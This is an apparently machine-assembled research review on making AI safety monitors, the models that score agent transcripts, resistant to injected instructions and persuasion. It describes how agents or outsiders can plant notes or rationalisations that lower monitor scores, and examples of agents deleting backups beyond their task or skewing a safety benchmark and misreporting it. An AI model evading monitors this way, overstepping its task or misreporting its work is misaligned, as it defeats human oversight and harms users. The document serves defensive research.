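# Training language-model monitors to resist injected instructions and persuasion in transcripts

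## What a monitor reads and how the text can mislead it

In AI safety, a monitor is a language model that reads the transcript, or record, of another model's work and scores it for misbehaviour. Monitors became necessary when developers began to use language models as agents, which run commands, edit files and fetch web pages to finish a task with little human supervision. An organisation running thousands of agents cannot have people read every transcript. A transcript contains the user's messages, the agent's own messages, its tool calls (the commands it issues to other programs), the results of those calls and, in some set-ups, the reasoning the agent writes out before it acts.

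The weak point of this arrangement is that the monitor judges text, and text can influence a language model. The monitored model, or an outsider whose web page or document it handles, can place instructions or arguments in the transcript that lower the monitor's score. One response is adversarial training, in which developers produce transcripts that cause the monitor to make errors, label them correctly and train the monitor on them. Few researchers have tried this on monitors. Most of the evidence comes from related systems, such as guardrails that filter what goes into and out of a chatbot, verifiers that check whether an answer is correct, and reward models that score answers during training. These systems also read text that somebody may have written to sway them. But they usually read much shorter material and look for bad answers rather than bad actions, so results from them are indirect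 evidence about monitors.

### From transcript to verdict

*How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor that reads nearly all the sessions of the coding agents OpenAI's own staff use. *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced an "auto mode" for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview. In this mode, a classifier decides whether a risky action may go ahead without the user's approval.

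*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes any LLM judge as a function, R = P<sub>θ</sub>(X, C). X is the material to be judged, C is the context for judging it (instructions, criteria and perhaps examples), θ stands for the model's weights and R is the result. A monitor is a judge for which X is one transcript and R is one score.

*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) includes the prompts it used, which show what C looks like in practice. The prompt for agent transcripts begins with a list of what counts as misbehaviour: tasks nobody requested, sabotage, attempts to evade oversight. It then gives guidance on looking for gaps between what the user requested, what the agent did and what the agent reported. The whole transcript follows between two plain-text markers, and after it is an instruction to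 answer "1" if the transcript matches the criteria and "0" if it does not. The score is the probability the model gives to "1" divided by the sum of its probabilities for "1" and "0", so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. In a second format, the model first reasons at length and then writes a number from 0 to 100. Token probabilities are of little use there because the model has usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so they no longer reflect how confident it is.

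A monitor's score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold and attaches a consequence to it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check. A fast first pass answers yes or no in one token, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a second pass, which reads the same input and reasons before deciding. If the second pass also flags the action, the system blocks it and gives the agent a reason, so the agent can look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in a human. OpenAI's monitor instead reviews actions after they have run and passes the more serious cases to people within half an hour. If a dangerous command's score is lowered, auto mode therefore runs the command immediately, whereas in OpenAI's system the command has already run and the lower score keeps people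 from reviewing it.

### One stream of tokens

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts text, and predicts the next one. The criteria, the transcript and the closing question of a monitor's prompt are all part of that sequence. Nothing inside the model separates X from C as the formula above does. David C makes this his central point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He writes that there are no data or instructions inside the model, only the next token.

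Older systems have also confused data with commands. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the problem in language models to one in the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a whistle into the receiver could act as a command. In the 1980s, a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for names or addresses. Programmers prevent this by fixing the query's structure before inserting the user's text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the same fix doesn't work for language models. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions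 wherever they appear. The paper also cites measurements in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably gave models a usable separation between instructions and data, and it concludes that designers have to enforce the separation outside the model.

A designer can protect an agent by taking away its tools or permissions while it handles a stranger's text. There is almost nothing to take away from a monitor, because its only output is the verdict, which is what the attacker wants to influence, and it cannot do its work without reading the suspect text. The designer can withhold parts of the transcript, as Anthropic does by hiding the agent's prose and the tool results from auto mode's classifier, but something that the attacker influences has to remain or there is nothing left to judge. Training can make the monitor less likely to go along with such text, but it probably cannot eliminate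 the risk. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection entirely, and advises designers to plan for the risk that remains.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) explains the mechanism in more detail. Chat models receive their input with tags that mark whether the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself is speaking. To find out how a model represents these roles internally, the researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell the tags apart. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. When the researchers applied the probes to other text, they found that a passage's style and its tag affect the same internal features, and that style has the stronger effect when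 the two conflict. A passage that imitates a trusted speaker therefore gains some of that speaker's authority.

These experiments tested chat models in general. The results apply to monitors to the extent that a monitor is a prompted chat model, which Martin and Roger describe as the usual case. A monitor may be even easier to mislead, because its transcript contains several speakers inside one message, with only plain-text markers separating them from the criteria.

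### Orders and arguments

An injection is text in the judged material written to instruct the model judging it. In David C's example, a recruiter has a language model score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. Persuasion is argument or justification that makes a forbidden action look acceptable, without instructing the monitor.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and the agent also deletes the only backup. A note in the transcript asking whoever scores it for the lowest score is an injection. The agent might also write that the backup was a duplicate and that the user had agreed earlier to its removal. This is persuasion if the claims are false or irrelevant. A monitor never has a good reason to obey a note about what score to give, so training can aim to make it ignore such notes completely. But the agent's justifications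 may be true, and a monitor that ignored them too would flag the deletion even when the user really had agreed to it.

Anthropic explicitly worries that an agent could persuade its classifier with rationalisations, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved an action. The classifier already has difficulty judging consent without such persuasion. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but treated an earlier remark by the user as permission for an action that the remark did not cover.

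Who wrote the text also matters. The monitored agent can place an injection anywhere in its own messages, reasoning or commands, and it has information about what it needs to hide. A third party has less control because its text enters through a tool result, such as a web page or a file. That text usually targets the agent, and the monitor then reads it in the transcript. Anthropic points out that an injection that takes over the agent may also get past the monitor.

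The two origins call for different labels in training data. If the monitored model writes a note to the monitor, the note is misbehaviour and the transcript should be labelled bad. If a stranger's web page contains an injection and the agent ignores it, the transcript should be labelled harmless. A training set with injections only in bad transcripts would teach the monitor to flag any injection, even one that the agent read on a web page and ignored.

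Of the two authors, only the monitored model becomes more skilled with each generation. Terekhov, Panfilov and colleagues found in *Adaptive Attacks on Trusted Monitors Subvert AI Control Protocols* that frontier models can already write effective injections against monitors without help.

### Catches and false alarms

At a given threshold, a monitor's recall is the share of bad transcripts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts it flags. Because bad transcripts are rare, a change in the false positive rate affects the number of flags people have to review much more than an equal change in recall.

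Suppose a company runs 100,000 transcripts through its monitor, and 20 of them are bad. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, the monitor flags about 500 harmless transcripts. With a recall of 80%, it also flags 16 of the bad ones. Reviewers then read about 516 transcripts and find real misbehaviour in about one of every 32. If an attack cuts recall to 30%, the monitor catches 6 bad transcripts and misses 14, but the total number flagged falls only from 516 to 506. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 20 between batches by chance, so someone who tracks only the total would not notice that the monitor now misses most of the bad transcripts.

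For the same reason, the number of flags a deployed monitor raises is a poor measure of how well it works. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that at one company roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. The denials show that the classifier blocks actions, but counting them can't show how many dangerous actions got through.

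Anthropic has published better figures from its own tests, which were scored per action rather than per transcript. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, the fast first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second pass also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two passes together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These agents were over-eager, not hostile, so 17% is the miss rate without any attack.

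Lowering a monitor's threshold raises both recall and false positives, which makes it hard to compare monitors at a single setting. The usual summary is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random bad transcript scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

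Two monitors can have the same AUC and still differ in the way that matters most. Suppose one catches no bad transcripts until its false positive rate reaches 1%, then catches all of them from there on. Another catches 99% of bad transcripts with practically no false alarms but ranks the last 1% below everything else. Both have an AUC of 0.99, but in the company above, the first would raise about 1,000 false alarms before its first catch.

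Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, met this problem with detectors of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a chatbot's refusals. Performance at low false positive rates decides whether a detector is fit for production, they argue, but recall at any single low rate is too noisy a measure. They therefore took the area under the curve between false positive rates of 0.001 and 0.1, with that axis on a logarithmic scale. Martin and Roger rescale the area to run from 0 to 1 and call it logAUC:

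$$\text{logAUC} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-3}^{-1} \text{recall}(10^{u})\,du$$

Here recall(10<sup>u</sup>) is the recall at the threshold where the false positive rate equals 10<sup>u</sup>, and the factor of one half appears because the range spans two powers of ten. False positive rates from 0.1% to 1% count as much as those from 1% to 10%. The two imaginary monitors now get different scores, 0.5 and 0.99. Guessing gives a logAUC of about 0.02, so a logAUC of 0.5 is far better than an AUC of 0.5.

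AUC and logAUC can both miss the effect of an attack because they depend only on how transcripts rank against each other. If every transcript in a test carries the same injection, and the injection lowers all scores equally, neither metric changes, but recall at a threshold the operator fixed beforehand may fall sharply.

### Training against the worst case

The standard statement of what adversarial training tries to achieve comes from image recognition, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out as a minimum over a maximum. Adapted to a monitor, it is:

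$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} L\big(\theta,\,a(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The pair (x, y) is a transcript and its correct label, bad or harmless, and 𝒟 is the distribution of such pairs. 𝒜 is the set of allowed attacks, and a(x) is the transcript as altered by attack a. L is the loss, a number that grows as the monitor's score moves away from the label. With the common choice of L, a bad transcript that scores 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that scores 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. The inner maximum is the loss under the attack that raises it most for that transcript. 𝔼 averages this loss over transcripts, and the outer minimum means choosing the monitor weights θ that make the average as small as possible.

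In the original setting, the attack alters the pixels of an image, and only changes too small for a person to notice are allowed. Changes to a transcript have no such obvious limit. The only firm requirement is that the attack leave the misbehaviour in place, because otherwise the transcript's label would be wrong.

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum by repeatedly taking small steps in the direction that raises the loss, returning to the allowed set after each step. They then trained the network on the altered images in the ordinary way. For some images they restarted the search from 100,000 random points, and the resulting losses were so similar that they conjectured, without proving it, that no other gradient-based search would do much better. Their best networks still classified over 89% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46%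 of small colour photographs. They also found that resisting attacks takes a considerably larger network than classifying clean images does. If the same is true of language models, operators who want small, cheap monitors will find it harder to make them resist attacks.

The inner maximum is much harder to find when the inputs are text. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the space of possible inputs is vast and diverse, and nobody can search every way to write a misleading paragraph. In practice, trainers use known attacks or an attacker model that writes new ones. In self-play, the attacker trains alongside the defender. The maximum therefore covers only the attacks that people or the attacker model have found.

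A small loss on every attack in 𝒜 guarantees that none of them will fool the monitor, but an attack outside 𝒜 still could. Even within 𝒜, the guarantee fails if the search missed the worst cases. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that, in practice, adversarial training strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that training a model against one kind of attack can give little protection against others. They trained reward models and two kinds of search model, all of which score text, against one attack family at a time. Training a reward model on word swaps chosen by following its gradients cut the success rate of such swaps from 95.3% to 68.3%. Natural-sounding swaps proposed by a second language model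 still succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%, though they needed more edits. When rerankers, the models that put search results in order, were trained on inserted sentences, the share of insertions that raised a passage's score fell from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success rate of gradient-guided swaps rose from 97.9% to 100%. A mixture of training methods generally gave the broadest protection, but no method protected completely against any attack.

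None of these models was a monitor, and Tamber and colleagues use "injection" to mean inserting an unrelated sentence or the search query, neither of which contains an instruction. The lesson applies to monitors if the types of attack they face differ as much from each other as swapping a word differs from inserting a sentence. Injected instructions and persuasion plausibly differ that much, but the experiment tested neither.

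The monitor can be trained toward this objective with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the trainer shows the monitor an attacked transcript together with the desired output. Martin and Roger compute the loss only on the final token, "1" or "0". In RL, the monitor produces its own output and the trainer rewards it if the verdict is right. In Martin and Roger's RL version, the monitor reasons about each transcript eight times, gives a score from 0 to 100 each time, and is rewarded each time the score falls on the correct side of 50. The update then reinforces the attempts that did better than the others.

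Martin and Roger drop a transcript when all eight attempts at it earn the same reward, because there is then no better attempt to favour. On attack data, this would mean that an attack that fools the monitor every time contributes nothing to this kind of RL, whereas under SFT it produces the largest loss and so a strong correction. RL would need attacks that work only some of the time. However, RL does give the monitor practice at reasoning, because the reward applies to the whole chain of thought that led to the verdict, and that ought to help against an argument the monitor has to weigh.

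It is unknown whether this helps. Martin and Roger compared SFT on the single token with RL, using agent transcripts without injections. SFT did about as well as RL, even when the monitor was allowed to reason at test time, and SFT followed by RL did best. They had not tuned their RL much, and they warn against taking the result as a reason to skip RL.

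## A monitor trained on injected requests and tested on agent transcripts

The comparison of SFT with RL used transcripts without attacks. In a smaller experiment from the same paper, Martin and Roger trained a monitor on harmful requests containing injections and tested it on agent transcripts with similar injections. This is the most direct evidence on adversarial training of a monitor, though it takes up only a short passage and an appendix. The paper is mainly about whether training a model on one classification task improves it at others. That question has to come first, because a trained monitor might resist injections only because it classifies better.

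### The models and the data

Martin and Roger worked mostly with Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, in versions with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added beside them. As in the SFT described earlier, the loss covered only the single answer token. The examples came from five datasets:

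| Dataset | Examples | Contents | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | 50,000 | Synthetic conversations with one user message and one reply | Whether the user wants help in causing cyber harm |
| Chemical harm | 50,000 | The same format | Whether the user wants help in causing chemical harm |
| ControlArena | 4,000 | Transcripts of AI agents at work on coding tasks | Whether the agent took a dangerous action that nobody requested |
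| IMDB | 25,000 | Film reviews | Whether the review is positive or negative |
| Covert reasoning | 1,500 | A model's written reasoning about a biology question | Whether the model was also working on a hidden maths problem |

A language model wrote the cyber conversations from a set of rules about which requests to block. For example, the rules block requests for help breaking into somebody's account but allow requests about defending a system. The model was prompted to avoid borderline cases, and in the conversations that break the rules, the assistant complies. Harmful examples therefore contain both a harmful request and a harmful reply, which makes them easier to recognise than an extra action an agent takes in the middle of a long coding task.

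The ControlArena transcripts come from *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) and cover four environments. Martin and Roger trained on two and kept the other two for testing, so even their "in-domain" monitor, which they trained on agent transcripts, was tested on environments absent from its training data.

### What carries over without attacks

Training on cyber conversations alone improved performance on agent transcripts 75% as much as in-domain training did. For example, if an untrained model had an AUC of 0.70 and the in-domain monitor reached 0.90, the cyber-trained monitor would reach 0.85. Among the datasets from other domains, the cyber dataset helped most and is the closest to the agent transcripts.

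Cyber data was also useful as a supplement. Qwen3-8B kept improving as the researchers added cyber conversations to a fixed set of agent transcripts, even when there were 14 times as many conversations as transcripts. The prompt gave different criteria for each type of example, which may have kept the model from becoming only a cyber-harm classifier, since training on two sets of criteria rewards a model for using the ones in the prompt.

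Single-token training also helped when the model reasoned before scoring, although the training data contained no reasoning. After training on cyber harm, Qwen3-8B's AUC in this format rose from 0.84 to 0.94, which means the chance that it ranked a random harmless example above a random bad one fell from 16% to 6%. To find out where such gains come from, Martin and Roger had the model reason about each transcript eight times. Before training, it noticed the agent's unrequested task in only some of the attempts. After training, it mentioned the task in nearly all of them, and was more likely to give a high score when it did. Its scores on harmless transcripts rose slightly but stayed well below 50.

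The researchers asked the cyber-trained model to summarise transcripts, to test separately whether it noticed a dangerous action and whether it judged the action suspicious. It mentioned the action no more often than before cyber training, but it more often described the action as suspicious. The model trained on agent transcripts improved in both respects. Cyber training seems to have changed how the model judged actions it could already detect. Persuasion targets the same judgement. For example, Anthropic's auto-mode classifier recognised a danger and then excused it. The summary test included no arguments in the agent's defence, so it doesn't show whether the improved judgement would withstand them.

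Two results suggest caution about this kind of transfer. Training on film reviews helped surprisingly much with covert reasoning, which Martin and Roger attribute partly to the untrained model's very poor calibration on that dataset. Some of the benefit of classification training may therefore not come from learning about misbehaviour. Transfer was also weak in an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, in which researchers fine-tuned models on half of a set of lie types to answer whether they had just lied. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest. Larger models that were prompted but not fine-tuned often did better than the fine-tuned detectors.

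### A new domain and a new position

For the injection experiment, Martin and Roger added injections to the user's messages in the cyber data. They generated them with a variant of an automated pipeline that Google's researchers had used against Gemini. To test the monitor, they inserted similar injections into the agent's own messages in transcripts from BashBench, one of the two held-out agent environments. Both the domain and the position of the injections were therefore new to the monitor.

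The untrained model was very vulnerable to the injections, and training it on cyber conversations with injections made it more robust. How much of this robustness carried over to the agent transcripts depended on the learning rate. At a well-chosen learning rate, training on cyber conversations *without* injections worked almost as well. Including injections mainly widened the range of learning rates that gave good results.

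The injected data therefore seems to protect against poor tuning. The researchers knew which learning rates worked because they could test on injected agent transcripts. An operator without such a test would have to guess, and injected training data reduces the harm from a bad guess. An operator who can produce injected agent transcripts can also train on some of them, and then depends less on transfer from another domain.

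The change in the injection's position probably matters less than it seems to. Only plain-text labels mark who wrote each message the monitor reads, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that a passage's style outweighed even a real role tag when the two conflicted. If that holds here, a monitor that has learned to resist an injection in one speaker's words will tend to resist it in another's.

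The test injections came from a pipeline like the one that produced the training injections, so they were not a new kind of attack. He, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe what can go wrong with this sort of test in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which studies defences for agents that must avoid carrying out injected instructions. Existing defences are reported to allow almost no successful attacks on fixed benchmarks, but these results collapse once an attacker can optimise against the deployed defence. He, Wang and Zhang attribute this partly to defences that recognise specific attack patterns without checking whether an embedded instruction is related to the user's task.

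A monitor can safely ignore any instruction about what score to give, but it still has to recognise one written in an unfamiliar form. Martin and Roger do not report testing the trained monitor against an attacker who rewrote the injections to defeat it, so their result is comparable to results on fixed benchmarks, where other defences also looked strong.

The paper also measured robustness with AUC, which would not change if an injection lowered all scores equally. Its injection results cover one environment and do not include persuasion.

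### Why training without injections might help

Training on a single task may make a model less responsive to any other instruction, which could explain why a monitor that has never seen an injection would become better at resisting one. Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested a defence called JATMO, which relies on this effect. JATMO takes a base model, which has not had the usual training to follow instructions, and fine-tunes it for one task. Here the task was summarising product reviews, and the training data contained no attacks.

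Suri and McCrae then attacked the models with two types of injection, 72 of each. Averaged over both types, the injections succeeded 9.7% of the time against a fine-tuned model with 0.5 billion parameters, 25.0% against one with 4 billion and 11.1% against one with 7 billion. They succeeded every time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, an instruction-trained model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same data. The comparison is rough, since GPT-3.5 Turbo also differs from the others in size and origin. Across the four models, those that wrote better summaries were easier to hijack.

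Qwen3 has had instruction training, so Martin and Roger's monitors started out more like GPT-3.5 Turbo than like the base models. Classification training did not make them less likely to follow instructions in general. On IFEval, a test of how well a model follows precise instructions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.854 before training on cyber harm and 0.856 after it. Any loss of responsiveness to instructions must therefore be limited to inputs that resemble the training data. Martin and Roger found such a loss when they changed the monitor's own instructions.

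### Overflowing and sticking

A monitor has to follow the criteria in its prompt and ignore instructions in the transcript. Single-task training doesn't directly reward either behavior. If the criteria are the same in every example, the model can reach a low loss by learning which conversations get a "1", without using the criteria. Martin and Roger identify two failures that follow from this.

The researchers use "overflowing" to describe a model applying a broader rule than its prompt sets out. They trained a model with a prompt that asked only about cyber attacks, and it began to flag chemical harm and misinformation as well, apparently because it had learned to detect harm in general. In "sticking", the model keeps applying the old rule after the prompt has changed. After training a model to classify harm, the researchers gave it similar conversations but asked whether the user was French.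 It kept answering "yes" to the kinds of harm it had seen in training, although it had previously answered the nationality question correctly.

Overflowing may also partly explain why cyber training transfers so well, though Martin and Roger do not test this. A model that has learned "flag anything harmful" from cyber conversations will do better on dangerous agent actions than one that has learned to flag only cyber attacks. This broad rule helps when the operator wants wide coverage but is a fault when the criteria are narrow.

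Sticking is the more serious problem for an operator who revises the monitor's criteria. If a company discovers that its agents have been disabling logs and adds this to the prompt, a monitor that sticks may still score familiar-looking transcripts by the old criteria, while the operator believes the new rule is in force. Martin and Roger did not see sticking when they moved from cyber conversations to agent transcripts, and they attributed this to the difference between the two kinds of data. That difference is absent in ordinary use, where the transcripts look the same after the criteria change.

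Following new criteria is difficult even for models without this training. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark that puts safety policies in the prompt, found that nearly all models did worse as the policies became less familiar. It also found that smaller guard models did much better when they judged one rule at a time. For example, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B's average score rose from 23.6% to 52.4%. Splitting a monitor's criteria into separate questions might help in the same way, though it would require more calls to the model.

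Martin and Roger's remedy is to train on general instruction-following data as well. Mixing the two kinds of data in the same batches works badly because a classification example contributes one token to the loss, while the average instruction example contributes about 4,000. With 3,000 classification examples and 200,000 instruction examples, the classification data contributes 3,000 tokens and the instruction data about 800 million, so the classification signal almost disappears.

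They therefore finished the classification training before starting the instruction training. Across the three model sizes, this performed comparably to classification training alone, and the second stage largely corrected both overflowing and sticking. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, multiplying the classification loss by 125 also counteracted the dilution. The researchers had each Qwen3 model write its own answers to the instruction data so that the instruction stage wouldn't teach it a new writing style. Training on another model's answers might erase more of what the classification stage had taught.

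Martin and Roger do not discuss whether the second stage preserves resistance to injections. If a monitor resists injections partly because it has become less responsive to instructions on familiar data, restoring that responsiveness could make it vulnerable again. Comparing results on the injected BashBench test before and after the second stage would settle the question.

Guardrail developers have tried to prevent the problem by changing the classification data. *LPG* (2026) pairs each training example with a newly sampled and shuffled list of policies, so the model almost never sees the same list twice. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which concerns image guardrails, shows the model the same image under two policies, one that blocks it and one that allows it, so a model that ignores the policy gets one of the two wrong. *Shieldstral* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite safe texts into unsafe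 ones for specific categories and trains the guardrail to tell similar categories apart. This method is aimed more at overflowing.

The paired design would suit monitors. A transcript in which an agent deletes a user's only backup should get a "1" if the criteria concern destructive actions and a "0" if they concern only attempts to disable logging. Such pairs teach the monitor to follow the criteria, and injected examples teach it to ignore instructions in the transcript. Training on both would make the monitor practise distinguishing its criteria from those instructions.

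### Does an injection count as evidence of harm?

Martin and Roger describe their training data as harmful cyber requests with injections added. They do not say whether any harmless example in training or testing contained an injection. The possibility discussed here is therefore an inference from the design, not a reported finding.

If only harmful examples contained injections, the monitor could fit the training data equally well by ignoring the injection and judging the request, or by flagging anything that looked like an injection. Flagging injections may well be easier to learn, because injections from one pipeline resemble each other more than harmful requests do.

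The transfer result alone doesn't distinguish between these rules. A monitor that follows the second rule, treating injection-like text as proof of harm, will do so in any domain and in any speaker's messages, so it too would appear to resist injections in agent transcripts. The test could distinguish the rules if its harmless transcripts also contained injections, because the second rule would give those transcripts high scores and lower the AUC sharply. If only the bad transcripts contained injections, the second rule would produce an excellent AUC. The model trained without injections could not have learned the second rule from its data, so its strong performance is easier to trust.

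Researchers have measured this kind of shortcut in related systems. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied chat models fine-tuned to reject injections, and separate filters that detect them. They express the condition for a shortcut as

$$I(\phi(x);z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x);z)$$

where z is the label, φ(x) is a surface feature of the text, such as a word or a position, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. When the surface feature reveals much more about the label than the writer's intent does, a model can reduce its loss by learning the feature.

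In one test, Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in the same prompt. Attacks in the defence's training data often come late in the prompt, so a model that had learned this pattern would tend to treat the second question as an attack. A Llama 3 model with a fine-tuning defence called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without the defence, it refused 4% of the second. The injections in Martin and Roger's training data were always in the user's message, and the benefit still carried over to the agent's messages, so their monitor probably did not learn a shortcut based on position, though it could still have learned one based on wording.

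To test the effect of wording, Li and colleagues took harmless sentences containing words common in attacks and removed those words. The false alarm rate of the filter ProtectAIv2 fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, so the words explain much of its error. The rate fell less for LakeraGuard, from 58.5% to 47.7%, and hardly changed for Deepset, so the words explain little of Deepset's error.

A monitor with such a shortcut could raise many more false alarms. At the company from the previous section, a false positive rate of 0.5% on 100,000 transcripts produced about 500 false alarms. Suppose 1% of the harmless transcripts contain injection-like text, because the agent read a hostile web page or worked on security software. If the monitor flags all of these, false alarms rise to about 1,500. Outsiders could add more by planting such text where agents will read it. If the operator responded by raising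 the threshold, the monitor would miss more ordinary misbehaviour.

Researchers could test for the shortcut by adding an injection to a copy of each transcript, both harmless and bad, and comparing the copy's score with the original's. A monitor that disregards injections should give the original and the copy about the same score, while one that has learned the shortcut will score the injected copy of a harmless transcript much higher. The injection should be in a tool result that the agent ignores, because an injection in the agent's own message, as in the BashBench test, would make the "harmless" label wrong.

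Ordinary adversarial training may fail to produce harmless transcripts that contain injections. The inner maximum in the previous section's formula selects attacks that raise the loss. An injected request for a low score lowers the loss on a harmless transcript, because a low score is correct there. The request raises the loss only after the monitor has begun to treat it as a sign of harm. A search repeated against the current monitor could then find it, but a set of attacks generated once, before training, would not include it. Trainers who use a fixed set therefore have to add harmless transcripts with injections themselves.

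Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, provide the closest measurement of what such examples can do. They trained a small model to detect injections and tested it on 339 harmless sentences that contained words typical of attacks. They first added 435 injections in formats that were rare in the basic training set, such as log files and spreadsheets. Then they looked for shortcuts by giving the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged was a word it had learned to distrust. A language model wrote 1,000 harmless examples with these words, and Li and Liu tried two ways of adding them to the training. The figures are the percentages of texts that the detector classified correctly:

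| Training | Harmless, with trigger words | Harmless, ordinary | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic set | 75.2 | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| Basic set and 435 more injections | 64.3 | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| The same, then fine-tuning on harmless trigger-word examples | 68.1 | 82.1 | 74.8 |
| The same, retrained from scratch with those examples included | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 |

The extra injections made the detector better at catching attacks but worse on harmless text with trigger words. Retraining with the harmless examples more than reversed this decline and slightly improved attack detection. Fine-tuning the already trained detector on the same examples recovered only a small part of the loss. If monitors behave the same way, developers should include injected harmless transcripts in training from the start, because later fine-tuning may not remove a shortcut the monitor has already learned.

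A monitor judges what the agent did, so its harmless examples must include real injections that the agent ignored. An injection detector's harmless examples need only contain suspicious words, because the detector is right to flag a real injection. Li and colleagues also recommend harmless examples that resemble attacks, but say it is unclear how these would affect the balance between rejecting attacks and accepting harmless text. For monitors, the paired test would measure both sides of that balance.

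## Monitors trained on synthetic misbehaviour, and a plan for repeated red-team rounds

Before trainers can add injections to agent transcripts, they need examples of both harmless and bad behaviour with reliable labels. Agents rarely scheme on their own, so Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety and sells a monitoring tool for coding agents, has worked with collaborators to generate the bad examples with language models. The work has produced monitors tuned on synthetic transcripts, and a plan to improve such monitors by attacking and retraining them over many rounds. Nobody was trying to manipulate the monitors when these results were obtained. The results carry over to manipulated transcripts only if monitors that are better at spotting misbehaviour are also harder to persuade to ignore it.

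### Misbehaviour written to a definition

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, the source of Martin and Roger's agent transcripts, is by Simon Storf and three colleagues, one of them at Apollo. They wanted to know whether a monitor developed entirely on synthetic transcripts would work on more realistic ones. They call the method constitutional because a strong model generates the examples from a written description of the unwanted behaviour.

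The researchers' description defines scheming as an AI system working toward goals that conflict with its task and deliberately hiding this from the people overseeing it. An agent that openly does something forbidden is therefore not scheming. They restricted their examples to clear violations, such as sabotage or secretly copying data out of a company, to avoid cases on which reasonable judges would disagree.

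The researchers built two pipelines and took 1,000 transcripts from each, half of them showing misbehaviour. In the first, called STRIDE, one model writes the whole transcript in a single response, including invented results for the agent's commands. Its prompt combines one of 77 settings with a user's task and, for transcripts that show misbehaviour, a hidden aim. A second model judges whether the transcript looks like a real agent's and explains what makes it look fake. The first model rewrites the transcript until it scores at least 7 out of 10 for realism, which usually takes three or four attempts.

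The second pipeline, Gloom, uses two copies of a model. One plays the agent and gets secret instructions to misbehave when the transcript is meant to show misbehaviour. The other plays the computer and invents the output of each command. Gloom's transcripts have a median length of about 21,800 tokens, compared with 4,500 for STRIDE, and their misbehaviour is more often spread over several steps. Gloom can also produce harmless transcripts in which the agent is clumsy or makes an honest mistake, so that a monitor cannot do well by flagging every error.

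In one STRIDE transcript, a user asks an agent to test two models on a safety benchmark. The agent finds 58 repeated questions, keeps the version of each with the easier difficulty rating, and tells the user it has improved the data's quality. The two models then look safer than they are. STRIDE's instructions to the model that writes the transcripts suggest plausible explanations like the agent's, so the synthetic data contain persuasion. But the writing model never saw how a monitor scored its transcripts.

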